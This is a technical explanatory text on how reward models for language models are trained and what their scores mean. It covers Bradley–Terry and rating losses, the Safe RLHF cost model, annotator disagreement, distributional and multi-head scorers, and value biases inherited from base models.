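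A single statistical model can also generate both ratings and comparisons. If a response's quality varies from one judgment to the next, a comparison checks which of two random draws is higher. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of such a model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* obtains Bradley–Terry by assuming that each response has a fixed true value and that the difference between annotators' personal biases follows a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Thurstone's model. In both models, scores are measured in units of the spread of opinion among annotators.

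### Safe and unsafe labels

For yes/no labels, the logistic function turns the score into a probability, as with the two-class head, and the loss is binary cross-entropy. With *t* = 1 for an unsafe response and *t* = 0 for a safe one,

loss = −*t* log σ(*r*) − (1 − *t*) log(1 − σ(*r*))

The score estimates the log-odds of the "unsafe" label, so zero means even odds and 1.2 implies a 77% chance that the response is unsafe. At a score of 1.2, the loss is 0.26 if the label is "unsafe" and 1.46 if it is "safe". Lambert gives the same loss for outcome reward models, which apply it at every token of the response.

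The meaning of a score of zero depends on the mix of labels in the training data. For example, half of the training responses might be unsafe but only 5% of the evaluated ones. If the safe and unsafe responses each look the same as they did in training, a response that scores zero then has a 5% chance of being unsafe rather than 50%.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes splitting each comparison into two separate examples, one labelled "preferred" and one "rejected", and training an ordinary classifier on them. The score then estimates the log-odds that a response wins a comparison, so zero means that it wins half the time. This scale has a fixed zero, but the response quality it corresponds to depends on the rival responses. If every rival in the data is dangerous, a mildly harmful response can score well above zero.

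### The Safe RLHF cost model

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined comparisons with safety labels. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together trained a second scorer, the cost model, whose score *C* rises with harm:

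loss = −log σ(*C*₁ − *C*₂) − log σ(*s*₁*C*₁) − log σ(*s*₂*C*₂)

Response 1 is the more harmful of the pair. The label *s* is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The comparison term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The two label terms are binary cross-entropy in a different notation, and they shrink when harmful responses score above zero and safe ones below.

If the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.4 are now the costs of a harmful response and a safe one, the comparison term is still 0.37. The label terms are 0.26 for the harmful response and 0.91 for the safe one, whose cost is positive when it should be negative. Adding 100 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.37 but raises the safe response's label term to 100.4. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that has a cost of zero and is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. This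 border is at zero for every prompt, so the label terms also remove the freedom to shift each prompt's scores separately.

Over three rounds of training, the cost models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly. They correctly classified 95.6% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The drop in classification accuracy after the first round may have come from the harder prompts that the researchers added by attacking their own model. Ranking was less accurate than classification, perhaps because many pairs contain two safe or two unsafe responses whose order is debatable.

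Dai and colleagues also tried using the raw score of a plain safety classifier as the cost, but training a language model against it improved harmlessness much less. Labels alone don't teach a scorer to tell a bad response from a worse one, and a model in training needs that distinction to improve gradually. The distinction matters less in an evaluation that only counts harmful responses.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparison term can push the score of a response labelled safe above zero because it is slightly more harmful than another safe response. They point out that *k* responses to a prompt have *k* labels but *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons (five labels and ten comparisons for five responses), so the comparisons should increasingly outweigh the labels as *k* grows.

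This seems overstated. Dai and colleagues' published formula includes two label terms for every comparison, so the balance between comparisons and labels doesn't shift as *k* grows. The two kinds of judgment are also compatible, since costs of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 rank five safe responses while keeping them all below zero. The terms can still conflict while a model of limited capacity is learning, and a response with a cost near zero may end up on the wrong side of it.

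Pandit and colleagues give examples of errors by the Safe RLHF cost model. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response is to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model gave this response 0.80, on the unsafe side. Pandit and colleagues' own scorer, trained with binary cross-entropy alone, gave it 0.05 on a scale where 0 is safe and 1 is unsafe. They report that their scorer agrees with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. But it also had different training data and a newer starting model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss. They also attribute some of the cost model's errors to words such as "lock picking", and changing the loss wouldn't necessarily fix those errors.

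### Testing the losses against each other

A fair test needs both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two responses to each prompt, then state which was better and by how much. They removed pairs with unclear or conflicting preferences, which left 6,766 for training. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with each loss and tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

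| Training | RewardBench overall | Safety category |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, helpfulness rating | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Squared error, five attributes | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Helpfulness rating, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 94.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons hardly matters as long as the loss uses the strength of preference. The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to be meaningful. Even the 1.5-point gap between squared error and plain Bradley–Terry should be interpreted cautiously, because the team chose the checkpoint and learning rate for each loss by RewardBench score. The training data also contained no unsafe content, so the safety scores show how well training on helpfulness transfers to refusals, not how well each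 loss works for training on safety judgments.

Combining the two kinds of data gave the best result in the table, apparently because they contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Comparisons derived from the ratings miss these preferences, and training on these comparisons after the ratings reached only 92.9. The order of training also mattered. Training on comparisons before ratings gave 92.2, probably because the comparison-trained scores ranged from about −35 to 5, so far from the 0-to-4 ratings that the squared error was huge at first.

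Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one scorer on both comparisons and ratings. It has two heads on a shared backbone, one trained with a Bradley–Terry loss and the other with squared error on attribute ratings, and the two datasets don't have to share any responses. They tested it by using its score to pick the best of up to 405 responses to unfamiliar prompts, then grading the picks with a larger reward model. The joint scorer beat one trained on comparisons alone, even when they used only its Bradley–Terry head. Training the two scorers separately and combining their outputs did worse than the comparison scorer alone, so the benefit seems to come from the shared backbone.

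They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high score on the comparison head guarantees a minimum average on the rating head. One assumption is that the two kinds of judgment broadly agree. The guaranteed minimum includes an error term that could be large, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to convert a comparison score into a rating.

These tests all measure how well a scorer ranks responses, not how well it grades a single response against a threshold, which is where the losses differ most.

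### Which scores can take a threshold

| Judgments and loss | What the score estimates | Threshold for a single response |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons or rankings, with or without strength | Position relative to other responses to the same prompt | None, only an order |
| "Preferred" and "rejected" labels, cross-entropy | Log-odds of beating a rival | Zero, but relative to the rivals |
| Ratings, squared error | Average rating | Any point on the rating scale |
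| Ratings, ordinal loss | Position among the learned cut-offs | The cut-offs |
| Safe and unsafe labels, cross-entropy | Log-odds of "unsafe" | Zero for even odds |
| Comparisons plus safety labels, as in Safe RLHF | Degree of harm | Zero for the safety border |

Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for filtering training data. Developers can use a regression score to remove every response below a fixed value, whereas they can use a Bradley–Terry score only to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. The score used for the threshold still has to measure the right quality, since a helpful response can be dangerous.

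An evaluator who has only a comparison-trained scorer can label some responses as safe or unsafe and fit a probability σ(*a r* + *d*) to them, where *r* is the score and *a* and *d* are new constants. This gives the whole scale a zero point, but it can't correct for scores being higher on some prompts than on others, because the same constants apply to every prompt.

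## What one number loses from the judgments in the data

A scalar scorer gives each response one score, but the judgments behind that score come from many people. They may disagree about which response is better, care more or less about the difference, judge by different criteria, or make the same choice for different reasons. Training merges most of these differences into the score, and nobody can recover them from it. For a safety evaluation, the most worrying case is a serious harm that only a few annotators noticed.

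### How often annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets that had previously been available only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses, and they disagreed about which was better in about 39% of pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each response, the figure was 24%.

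Most of these disagreements weren't annotation mistakes. In samples sorted by cause, with several causes allowed per pair, response length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or mind less than others, contributed to 14% and 24%. In MultiPref, 20% involved two different ways of refusing a request, and 5% whether to refuse at all. The samples were small, but they cast doubt on the usual practice of taking a majority vote and treating the other labels as noise.

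The scores from ordinary reward models barely reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response, and by 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses. They also tested whether a small score difference could identify disputed pairs. In eight tests of single-score models, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

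Reward-model scores also track average human ratings less closely when people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the scores correlated at 0.33 with average human ratings across all examples, but at about zero on one subset of the most disputed examples. This may be partly because averages of split ratings tend to lie close together, which leaves less variation to predict.

### A serious harm that one annotator in ten notices

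Suppose responses A and B both explain how to clean a bathroom. Ninety percent of annotators slightly prefer A because it is clearer. The other 10% know that one of its steps produces a poisonous gas, and they strongly prefer B. If Δ is A's score minus B's, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

−0.9 log σ(Δ) − 0.1 log(1 − σ(Δ))

It is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.9, so the fitted gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2 in favour of A.

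Now suppose A's clarity is worth 1 unit to each person in the majority, and the gas harms each person in the minority by 50 units. On average, A is worse than B by 4.1 units, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1. B is better on average whenever the harm exceeds 9 units. But the fitted gap is 2.2 whether the harm is 5 units or 5,000, because a comparison records only which response each person chose.

The obvious fixes can still leave A ahead. Multiplying the loss by the strength of preference, with 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", reduces the gap to ln(9/3), about 1.1, which still favours A. Taking a majority vote first makes the problem worse, because every label then favours A and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Ratings can also fail if the scale is too short to represent a harm 50 times as important as clarity. On a scale from 0 to 4, if the majority rates A 4 and B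 3 while the minority rates A 0 and B 3, the averages are 3.6 for A and 3.0 for B.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed the general problem. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the scorer's input, such as who the annotator was or which criterion they applied. Their main theorem concerns the order in which a scorer trained on pooled comparisons ranks the responses. It matches the order of their Borda counts, named after a voting rule:

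Borda count of A = average, over the responses in the set, of the probability that A beats that response

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons, and an equal chance of comparing any pair. It also assumes that the scorer can give each response any score independently of the others, which a real network can't do because it computes all scores with the same weights. The loss must also have a minimum, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. Actual training meets these conditions only roughly, so the theorem describes which scores minimize the loss rather than exactly what a given model will do.

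The Borda count picks the majority's choice between two responses, but with three it can pick one that loses a head-to-head vote. Suppose three out of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so it would win any head-to-head vote. But A's average against its two rivals is 60%, while B's is 70%, because all five annotators prefer B to C. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these preferences gives B 0.31, A 0 and C −1.24. These scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

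*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this failure as a known property of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head. Without C in the data, A would have the higher score. A response's rank can therefore depend on which other responses the developers collected, even if nobody's opinion of it changes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the order does match the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This could be roughly true of two bread recipes. It is less plausible when one response contains a danger that few people recognise, because opinions of that response vary much more.

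They also prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from comparisons alone. In the cleaning example, A is better on average if the harm is 5 units and B is better if it is 50, but the annotators make the same choices in both cases. Ratings on an unrestricted scale would distinguish the two cases, because training with squared error makes the score converge to the average.

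An average, though, gives great weight to extreme opinions, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". The Borda count gives such opinions less weight, but annotators can still gain influence by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

### Cycles and unlike faults

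A single score per response can't represent some sets of preferences. For example, three equally large groups of annotators might judge responses A, B, and C by different criteria. The first cares most about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. The second wants brevity and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants caution and ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's, which is impossible.

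A scorer does best here by giving all three responses the same score, which implies that people are split evenly on every pair. Even with more data, its loss can't fall below 0.69, whereas the correct probabilities would give 0.64. One person can produce the same cycle by judging each pair on a different criterion. A model that takes both responses as input, like Pan's encoder, can represent a cycle, but it can't grade a response on its own.

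Equal scores can also hide differences between faults. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a linear head measures position along one direction, *u*, and movement in the 4,095 directions orthogonal to *u* doesn't change the score. A bread recipe with the wrong oven temperature, a rude but correct answer and a set of lock-picking instructions might all score −1. An evaluator that treats everything below −0.5 as harmful would then label all three harmful. The score doesn't show how they differ, though the backbone may well represent those differences.

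### Predicting a range of scores

One remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. The simpler one outputs an average μ and a spread *s*, and treats the score as normally distributed:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, the categorical model, outputs a probability for each of several fixed score values. Both versions add little computation and train on ordinary comparisons.

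Comparisons don't measure the spread directly. For the 90/10 pair, the fraction inside Φ has to be 1.28, but the model fits equally well whether all the spread belongs to A or all of it belongs to B. This matters if a developer ranks responses by a pessimistic estimate such as the 1st percentile, which is μ − 2.33*s*, because B ranks higher if the spread belongs to A, and A ranks higher if it belongs to B. Only comparisons with other responses can determine how the spread is divided between them.

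To test the idea, the researchers used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models weren't given the criterion for each pair. The researchers then measured how often each scorer rated the harmful answer above the safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Scorer | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
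|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring with the 1st percentile of the categorical model's distribution roughly halves the standard scorer's error rate but lowers helpfulness accuracy by two points. If the developer instead averages the distribution into one number, the categorical model does worse than the standard scorer. A scorer trained on harmlessness alone has a far lower error rate than either, so a developer who knows which criterion each annotator used should keep the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separate.

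This experiment mixed two known criteria, but Zhang and colleagues tested a similar head on actual disagreement between people, training it to predict the distribution of annotators' labels. On MultiPref it identified disputed pairs with an AUROC of 0.62, against 0.46 for a standard scorer trained on majority labels. Both picked the preferred response about 66% of the time. A version that predicted the probability of each rating reached an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is still weak, because it would rate a random undisputed pair as more contentious than a random disputed one about a third of the time. Training also requires every annotator's label, which many datasets don't publish.

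*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts quantiles of ratings instead. To learn the 5% quantile, the loss is 19 times as large for a prediction that is too high as for one that is equally far too low. In the rating version of the cleaning example, A's average is 3.6, but its 5% quantile is 0 because 10% of annotators gave it a 0. The 5% quantile therefore shows the harm that the average hid, provided the training data contain those individual ratings.

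Dorka's data mostly lacked conflicting labels for the same response, and he leaves training on such labels to future work. The ranges his model predicts therefore come largely from similar responses that received different scores. The model predicts 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, using 361 linear layers. Training these layers takes little compute because the backbone stays frozen.

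A small network then assigns each attribute a weight based on the prompt, and the model adds up the weighted quantiles. Adding quantiles can erase separate peaks, although Dorka describes the result as a mixture that can have several. Suppose a response is certain to get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and each attribute has a weight of one half. Every quantile of the sum is then 0.5, so the combined distribution is a single point. A true mixture would have half its probability at 0 and half at 1, so the conflict between the two scores would remain visible.

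For benchmarks, the model reduces the distribution to its average. It scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one value per attribute. On safety it did worse, at 91.1 against 92.2. Dorka also trained a chat model using a pessimistic version of the score. The chat model's worst responses improved, but he measured this with the same reward model he had used to train it.

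*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares predicted distributions with the ratings individual people gave to HelpSteer2 responses. The predicted distributions were closer to those ratings than single scores or one fixed distribution for all responses, and they had several peaks more often where people disagreed strongly. This is better evidence that the distributions are accurate than pairwise accuracy, which could be high even if the distributions were wrong.

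### One head per safety rule

A single score also loses the criterion behind a judgment, which a model can represent with a separate head for each criterion. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, trained a scorer with ten heads, one for each safety rule, such as protecting privacy or avoiding discrimination. They used Llama 3 70B to rate each response in about 70,000 pairs on every rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. The heads therefore learn to predict a language model's ratings, although the researchers checked those ratings against human preferences.

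Their method, ENCORE, combines the ten scores with fixed weights based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the ratings are spread over the possible values:

weight of rule *k* = exp(−*H*ₖ / 2) / sum of exp(−*H*ⱼ / 2) over all rules

*H* is the entropy of a rule's ratings in the training data. A rule whose ratings are spread more widely gets a lower weight. Li and colleagues chose this weighting because such rules were worse at predicting which response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules. The pattern also held with 20 rules and a smaller rating model. Computing the weights takes almost no computation once the ratings exist.

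All the scorers in this comparison use Llama 3.1 8B, and the figures are accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs.

| Scorer | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| One head, trained on comparisons | 82.7% |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 85.5% |
| Ten heads, weights learned by a small network | 86.0% |
| Ten heads, entropy weights | 88.5% |

Most of ENCORE's improvement over equal weights comes from one subset of 136 pairs, on which it got about 17 more right. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the scorer should prefer an answer to a refusal, ENCORE scored 72.4%, slightly below the learned weights' 73.6%.

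The theoretical argument for entropy is weaker than the correlation. Li and colleagues prove that a rule unrelated to people's preferences receives almost no weight in training, but they assume that any high-entropy rule is unrelated to them. A rule that rates every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0 predicts every preference correctly, yet its ratings are evenly split, so its entropy is higher than that of a rule that gives nearly everything a 1. Low entropy can mean only that violations are rare. Favoring low-entropy rules therefore gives rare harms a high weight, which may be desirable but doesn't make the ratings more reliable.

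Adding up the heads' scores also brings back the original problem. With ten equal weights, a response that breaks one rule completely and satisfies the other nine scores 0.9, higher than one that falls slightly short on every rule and scores 0.85. An evaluator can catch the first response by setting a threshold for each rule and flagging anything that fails one of them, but false positives then accumulate. If each rule wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and the errors are independent, ten rules together flag about 18% of them.

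### Whether labelled heads measure what their labels say

A separate safety score is useful only if it measures safety. An informal 2026 audit that wasn't peer reviewed tested this on ArmoRM's 19 heads by checking how often each head gave the preferred response the higher score. A head passed if it was right on at least 65% of pairs with a consistent difference in scores. Only one head passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 passed on RewardBench.

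In most preference data, the better response is better in several ways, so the auditor also built pairs from HelpSteer2 whose ratings differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and at most 1 on each of the others. The verbosity head, which had been right on 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs, was right on 95% of the pairs that isolated verbosity. The complexity head's accuracy rose from 38% to 86%, although the second figure comes from only 35 pairs. On the 200 pairs that isolated helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time and heads labelled safety and harmlessness 71%, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

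The auditor concludes that whether a head appears to match its label depends on the test data as well as the model. The auditor sensibly adds that a head can measure its attribute correctly even if people's overall preference depends on something else, that ArmoRM's combined score still works well, and that the conclusions about safety are speculative.

The auditor may also have attached the wrong names to some of ArmoRM's outputs. The audit uses engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness as names for heads, but none of these is in the list of ArmoRM attributes in Dorka's appendix. The results for safety and harmlessness therefore need checking before anyone relies on them. The verbosity and complexity results look sounder because both names are on the list, but those heads were trained on HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, so the test was close to their training data.

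### Written feedback and strength of preference

Written feedback can preserve the reason for a judgment. If an annotator writes "the second step produces a poisonous gas", that explains something a choice between A and B leaves out. Several methods train on such feedback. SynRM appends a stronger model's critique to each response before scoring it. CLoud trains the scorer to write its own critique first. Sequence-to-sequence reward modelling trains the model to produce text, such as an improved response, and derives the reward from token probabilities. This requires the output head that the scalar conversion removes.

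*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested SynRM and CLoud on a small scorer, Qwen2.5-3B, with 10,000 prompts and GPT-4o as the stronger teacher model. When GPT-4o supplied all the preferences, ordinary comparison training reached 70.3 on RewardBench. SynRM reached 75.4 and CLoud only 64.2, perhaps because a model of this size writes poor critiques. However, SynRM needs a new critique from the teacher for every response it grades.

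RM-Distiller, the researchers' own method, uses the teacher only during training. It adds three things to ordinary comparisons:

1. The teacher gives both responses a score, and the scorer learns to reproduce the difference between them. If the teacher gives 9 and 4 while the scorer's own scores differ by 2, the loss is (2 − 5)² = 9.
2. The teacher explains what is wrong with the rejected response and corrects it with as few changes as possible. For a question about the last item of a Python list, it changes `L[0]` to `L[-1]` and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The scorer then can't rely on differences in length or style.
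3. The scorer keeps its output head during training and also learns to predict the teacher's text. If the teacher is open and has the same vocabulary, the scorer learns to match its probabilities for every possible next token as well.

With GPT-4o as the teacher, adding these in turn raised the RewardBench score from 70.3 to 72.7, 76.8 and 79.5. The first step, which passes on strength of preference, contributed the least. GPT-4o doesn't meet the condition for matching probabilities, so in that experiment the scorer learned only from the text. With the open Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the final score was 80.2. The extra computation is in training, where the teacher has to score, diagnose and rewrite thousands of responses. Grading still takes a single forward pass.

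The finished scorer outputs one number. The teacher's explanations help create better training pairs, but an evaluator can't recover them from the score. The loss uses score differences, so it doesn't determine the zero point. Since a single teacher supplies the preference strengths, the data doesn't include disagreement between people. If GPT-4o misses the poisonous gas, the scorer will learn to score response A higher by the margin GPT-4o assigns.

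## What the scorer keeps from its base model

A newly converted scorer has a backbone trained to predict text and a small, untrained head. Preference training adjusts the backbone but rarely uses enough data to change it fundamentally. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out that pretraining, the original training on next-word prediction, uses many orders of magnitude more data than preference training.

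The comparisons also cover few of the texts that a scorer will later grade. For a response unlike any in the training data, the score is still *u* · *h*, and *h* depends largely on how the base model learned to represent text. For example, a scorer might learn from the comparisons to give low scores to lock-picking instructions. It will then give low scores to instructions for disabling a car's immobilizer or not, depending on how similar their hidden state is to that of the lock-picking instructions. Scorers with different base models could fit the same comparisons equally well and still score the immobilizer instructions differently.

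### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reveals such differences by scoring every token in a model's vocabulary as the answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This produces a complete ranking of one-token answers, including code fragments and emoji, with about 128,000 entries for a model based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Google's Gemma 2. The paper tested ten open reward models. Nine were in the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best one with 2 billion parameters.

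Two scorers from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked words very differently. The Gemma-based one put "LOVE" first and ranked "wonder" and "hope" near the top. The Llama-based one put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" high.

The evidence from all ten models was weaker. Base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how closely two scorers' rankings agreed. But scorers close together on the leaderboard also had similar rankings. In a regression that included leaderboard position, developer and model size, the effect of the base model was not significant at the 5% level.

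Reward models may also inherit a preference for common words. Christian and colleagues found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and in some models this held even after they controlled for how positive or negative each word was. They suspect that the base model's tendency to give common words high probability affects the scores, but they call for more work to test this.

They also compared the scorers with 1.8 million votes on EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation) was 0.29. It was 0.19 among the 100 items people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. Most scorers placed "The Holocaust", which people ranked last, substantially higher. The site's visitors aren't a representative sample, but weak agreement on the lowest-ranked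 items is a concern for anyone who wants to use these scorers to grade harm.

Some of these faults have sources other than the base model. People ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, but the scorers ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers think the likely cause is preference data in which identity groups appear disproportionately in rejected responses.

### Agency and communion

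In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested the base-model effect on the same ten scorers with more prompts. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and varied the adjective, the ending ("ever", "of all time") and the request for a one-word answer. To classify the answers systematically, they used dictionaries compiled by psychologists. The main dictionary covers agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship).

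When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based scorers ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based scorers did. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the scores depended on the question as well as the words.

The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = 0.40 to 0.43). If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The groups overlap considerably, but the difference is easier to see among the highest-scoring answers. The top ten tokens for Gemma-based scorers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama-based scorers included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

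A second dictionary, based on moral foundations theory, gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based scorers ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based scorers ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The same family ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher on both prompts, which looks more like a general tendency to reward those words than a difference in values.

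Ten scorers are also a small sample. Six use Llama and four use Gemma, and two of the Gemma scorers are successive versions of one model from the developer Skywork. The 54 prompts are variations on two questions, so the result holds across different wordings but may not extend to other subjects.

### The same split in the base models

If the scorers inherited these differences, the original language models should show them too. Christian and colleagues checked the log probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. They found the same pattern, including the reversal when the prompt asks for the worst thing, in both the chat versions and the versions trained only to predict text, so the pattern appears before any chat or preference training.

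They then looked for the words on which the two language models differed most. They did this with an implicit reward model, treating the log-ratio of Llama's probabilities to Gemma's as a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain log-ratio is a poor guide, though, because it can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

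weighted log-ratio = ½ (*p* + *q*) (log *q* − log *p*)

Let *p* be Gemma's probability for a token and *q* be Llama's. If *p* = 10⁻¹² and *q* = 10⁻⁹, the plain log-ratio is 6.9, but the weighted one is almost zero. If *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, the plain log-ratio is 1.6 and the weighted one is 0.48.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted log-ratio between the copy and the original recovered those words. When they used the measure to compare the ordinary Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, Llama most favoured the token "Freedom", and Gemma most favoured "Love", apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. This comparison used one prompt, but the results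 make it unlikely that the split is a quirk of the two small models.

### How much preference training removes

The ten public scorers differ in training data and method as well as base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own scorers from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They trained each scorer with the Bradley–Terry loss and LoRA for two passes through either 77,000 comparisons from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified-Feedback. They saved a copy of each scorer every 1,000 steps and used each copy to score the whole vocabulary.

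In the Skywork run, the gap between the two scorers was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. Training raised the Gemma scorer's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". It had the opposite effect on the Llama scorer, raising "families" and lowering "decision". But the ranks settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained at the end.

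The number of comparisons mattered, but their source made little difference. In these runs, reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Many scorers are trained on far fewer, including the HelpSteer2-Preference models, which had under 7,000.

The figure of 100,000 pairs comes from one pair of models and doesn't hold for every base model. In an exploratory run, a scorer built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma scorer did. The gap didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data and may have widened. It remained after training on 106,000 Unified-Feedback pairs.

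The training runs cover only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters and two dimensions of value, and removing differences on many dimensions at once might take more data. LoRA restricts how much the backbone can change, so full training might erase more of these differences. All the answers are single words or tokens. The 2025 study did search for longer high-scoring answers, using an algorithm designed for jailbreaks, and found similar patterns, but only for one scorer and without formal tests.

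These experiments show that the same preference data can produce scorers with different values. An evaluator could check for this by grading the same responses with scorers built on different base models. None of the experiments graded harmful responses, so we can't tell from a preference for "freedom" over "love" how many dangerous answers a scorer would miss.

A scorer's base model may also affect how it rates responses from related models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites a RewardBench 2 result that reward models rank responses from their own base-model lineage slightly higher on average. If a safety evaluation used such a scorer to compare several chat models, those sharing its lineage could have a small advantage unrelated to how harmful their responses are.

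### Skills that come with the backbone

Much of a scorer's ability to judge responses comes from its base model, so developers wouldn't want to erase everything it inherits. Ahrabian and colleagues trained scorers from 40 chat models with up to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same recipe for each. Replacing the Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved RewardBench results by 3% to 14%. The chat models' scores on several standard benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with the accuracy of the resulting scorers.

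Developers who choose a base model for its accuracy also get its biases, and they have tended to choose from the same family. In December 2024, more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench used a Llama 3 model. Two popular scorers may therefore agree partly because they were built from the same family of models.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to protect the useful features during training, arguing that a randomly initialized head distorts them. The first updates move each hidden state along *u* while *u* is still a random direction, so the backbone adapts to a head that is almost untrained.

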